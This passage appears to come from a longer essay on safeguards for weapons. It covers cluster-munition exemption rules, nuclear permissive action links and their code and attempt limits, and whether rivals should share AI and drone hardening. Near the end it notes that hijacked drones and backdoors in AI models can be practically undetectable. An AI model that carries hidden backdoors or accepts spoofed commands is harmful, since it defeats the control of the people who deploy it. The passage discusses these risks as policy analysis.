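Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA side event at the 13th Meeting of States Parties* says the study informed the negotiations. The organisation helped produce the study, so it has reason to emphasise its influence, but the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions did match the study's recommendations. The Convention bans the M85 and does not use a failure rate to decide which weapons are legal. Norway had bought M85 bomblets after seeing the manufacturers' test results, but then argued against exempting them.

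The convention does exempt some weapons with explosive submunitions, provided that they have all five of these features:

1. The weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

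The M85 falls far short of these requirements. A shell holds 49 M85s, each weighs 292 grams, and they cannot detect targets. An inspector could count and weigh them, so limits on number and weight are far easier to enforce than a limit on the failure rate.

Under the third feature, a submunition's ability to find its own target is a reason to permit it. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that search the ground with heat sensors and radar and fire at a vehicle they detect. Because each submunition selects the vehicle within an area the crew chose, it arguably counts as an autonomous weapon. The convention doesn't require testing whether it selects correctly or can resist decoys. King and colleagues thought that firing enough of these weapons for a statistically meaningful test would be prohibitively expensive.

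Some governments still hope for a technical solution. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, issued with a new edition of the M85 study, cites Lithuania's 2024 notice of withdrawal from the convention and rejects claims that anyone can make a bomblet with a 1% failure rate in combat.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear locks have a better record, partly because they serve a narrower purpose, which is to prevent unauthorized use. In 1960 members of the US Congress toured bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single young American soldier. An allied pilot, a rebellious officer or a thief might have been able to use one. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

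A permissive action link is a coded switch in a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, the switch blocks a step needed to arm the weapon, so the weapon can't produce a nuclear explosion in the normal way. Early versions had simple combination locks, while later ones used codes of six or twelve digits and shut down after a few wrong attempts. Designers put the switch deep inside the weapon so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it.

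The limit on attempts matters as much as the length of the code. A six-digit code has a million possibilities. A machine that tried one every second would find the right one in about six days on average. If the weapon allows only ten attempts, a thief who guesses has a one in 100,000 chance of unlocking it.

Nuclear locks, like hardened AI, face a determined attacker, while the timer on a mine does not. Engineers can still measure much of the locks' strength because a code is either right or wrong, though the locks can't stop someone who has obtained the code. The software in the HACMS helicopter was similarly measurable because its designers could state exactly which commands it should accept, but nobody can define a legitimate target that precisely.

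The armed forces did not always welcome the locks. American submarine missiles had none for decades, because the navy feared that a submarine out of contact could not fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the air force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denied it. Those codes controlled the missiles, not the warheads, but if Blair was right, a strong lock gave almost no protection because its users had chosen a trivial code.

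Coded locks prevent unauthorised use, but the main objection to nuclear weapons is that a government might use them on purpose. The locks may have made it easier to keep more nuclear weapons near the front. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe rose from about 3,000 in 1960 to about 7,300 in 1971. The Cold War was the main cause, but Congress would probably have objected more strongly if the weapons had stayed unlocked. Limits on testing and the number of missiles came from treaties.

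### Why tell a rival about a safeguard

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to take similar precautions. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The United States disclosed that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked, but kept the codes and detailed designs secret. The Soviet Union later used coded locks too. The American example may have encouraged this, although Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep generals from launching missiles without permission.

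The United States had a selfish reason to share the idea of nuclear locks, because an unauthorised Soviet missile would probably have landed on America or one of its allies. To illustrate with invented figures, if the risk of such a launch were one in 1,000 each year, the total risk over 40 years would be about 3.9%. If locks reduced the annual risk to one in 5,000, the total would fall to 0.8%. Even a small reduction would have been worth a great deal to the United States, and locks did not make a missile more accurate or harder to shoot down.

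In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement based on this common interest. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as it saw fit, and to warn the other immediately of an incident that might lead to nuclear war. The agreement set no technical standard and allowed no inspections. It resembled the CCW's 2019 principle on hacking in that respect, but the duty to warn went further than anything states have agreed about autonomous weapons.

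Much of the work on hardening drones would be less attractive to share with a rival. Ukraine protects its cities by spoofing Russian drones, so helping Russia build better receivers would lead to more Ukrainian deaths. Robust detectors would help an enemy find camouflaged tanks. Even software that checks where each command came from could be harmful to share, since a Ukrainian unit used false commands to bring down Russian drones.

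Rivals could more safely share safeguards that only stop an attack, such as software that recognises a red cross or shuts a weapon down after a set time. In peacetime, they could also gain from helping each other prevent third parties from hijacking their weapons. If terrorists took over a Chinese drone and attacked an American ship, both governments would have reason to wish China had secured it better.

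A rival's trust also depends on what a country shares. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, but The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. An army would have even more reason to distrust a hardened model from a rival, because some backdoors are practically undetectable. Rivals would therefore do better to share training methods than finished models.
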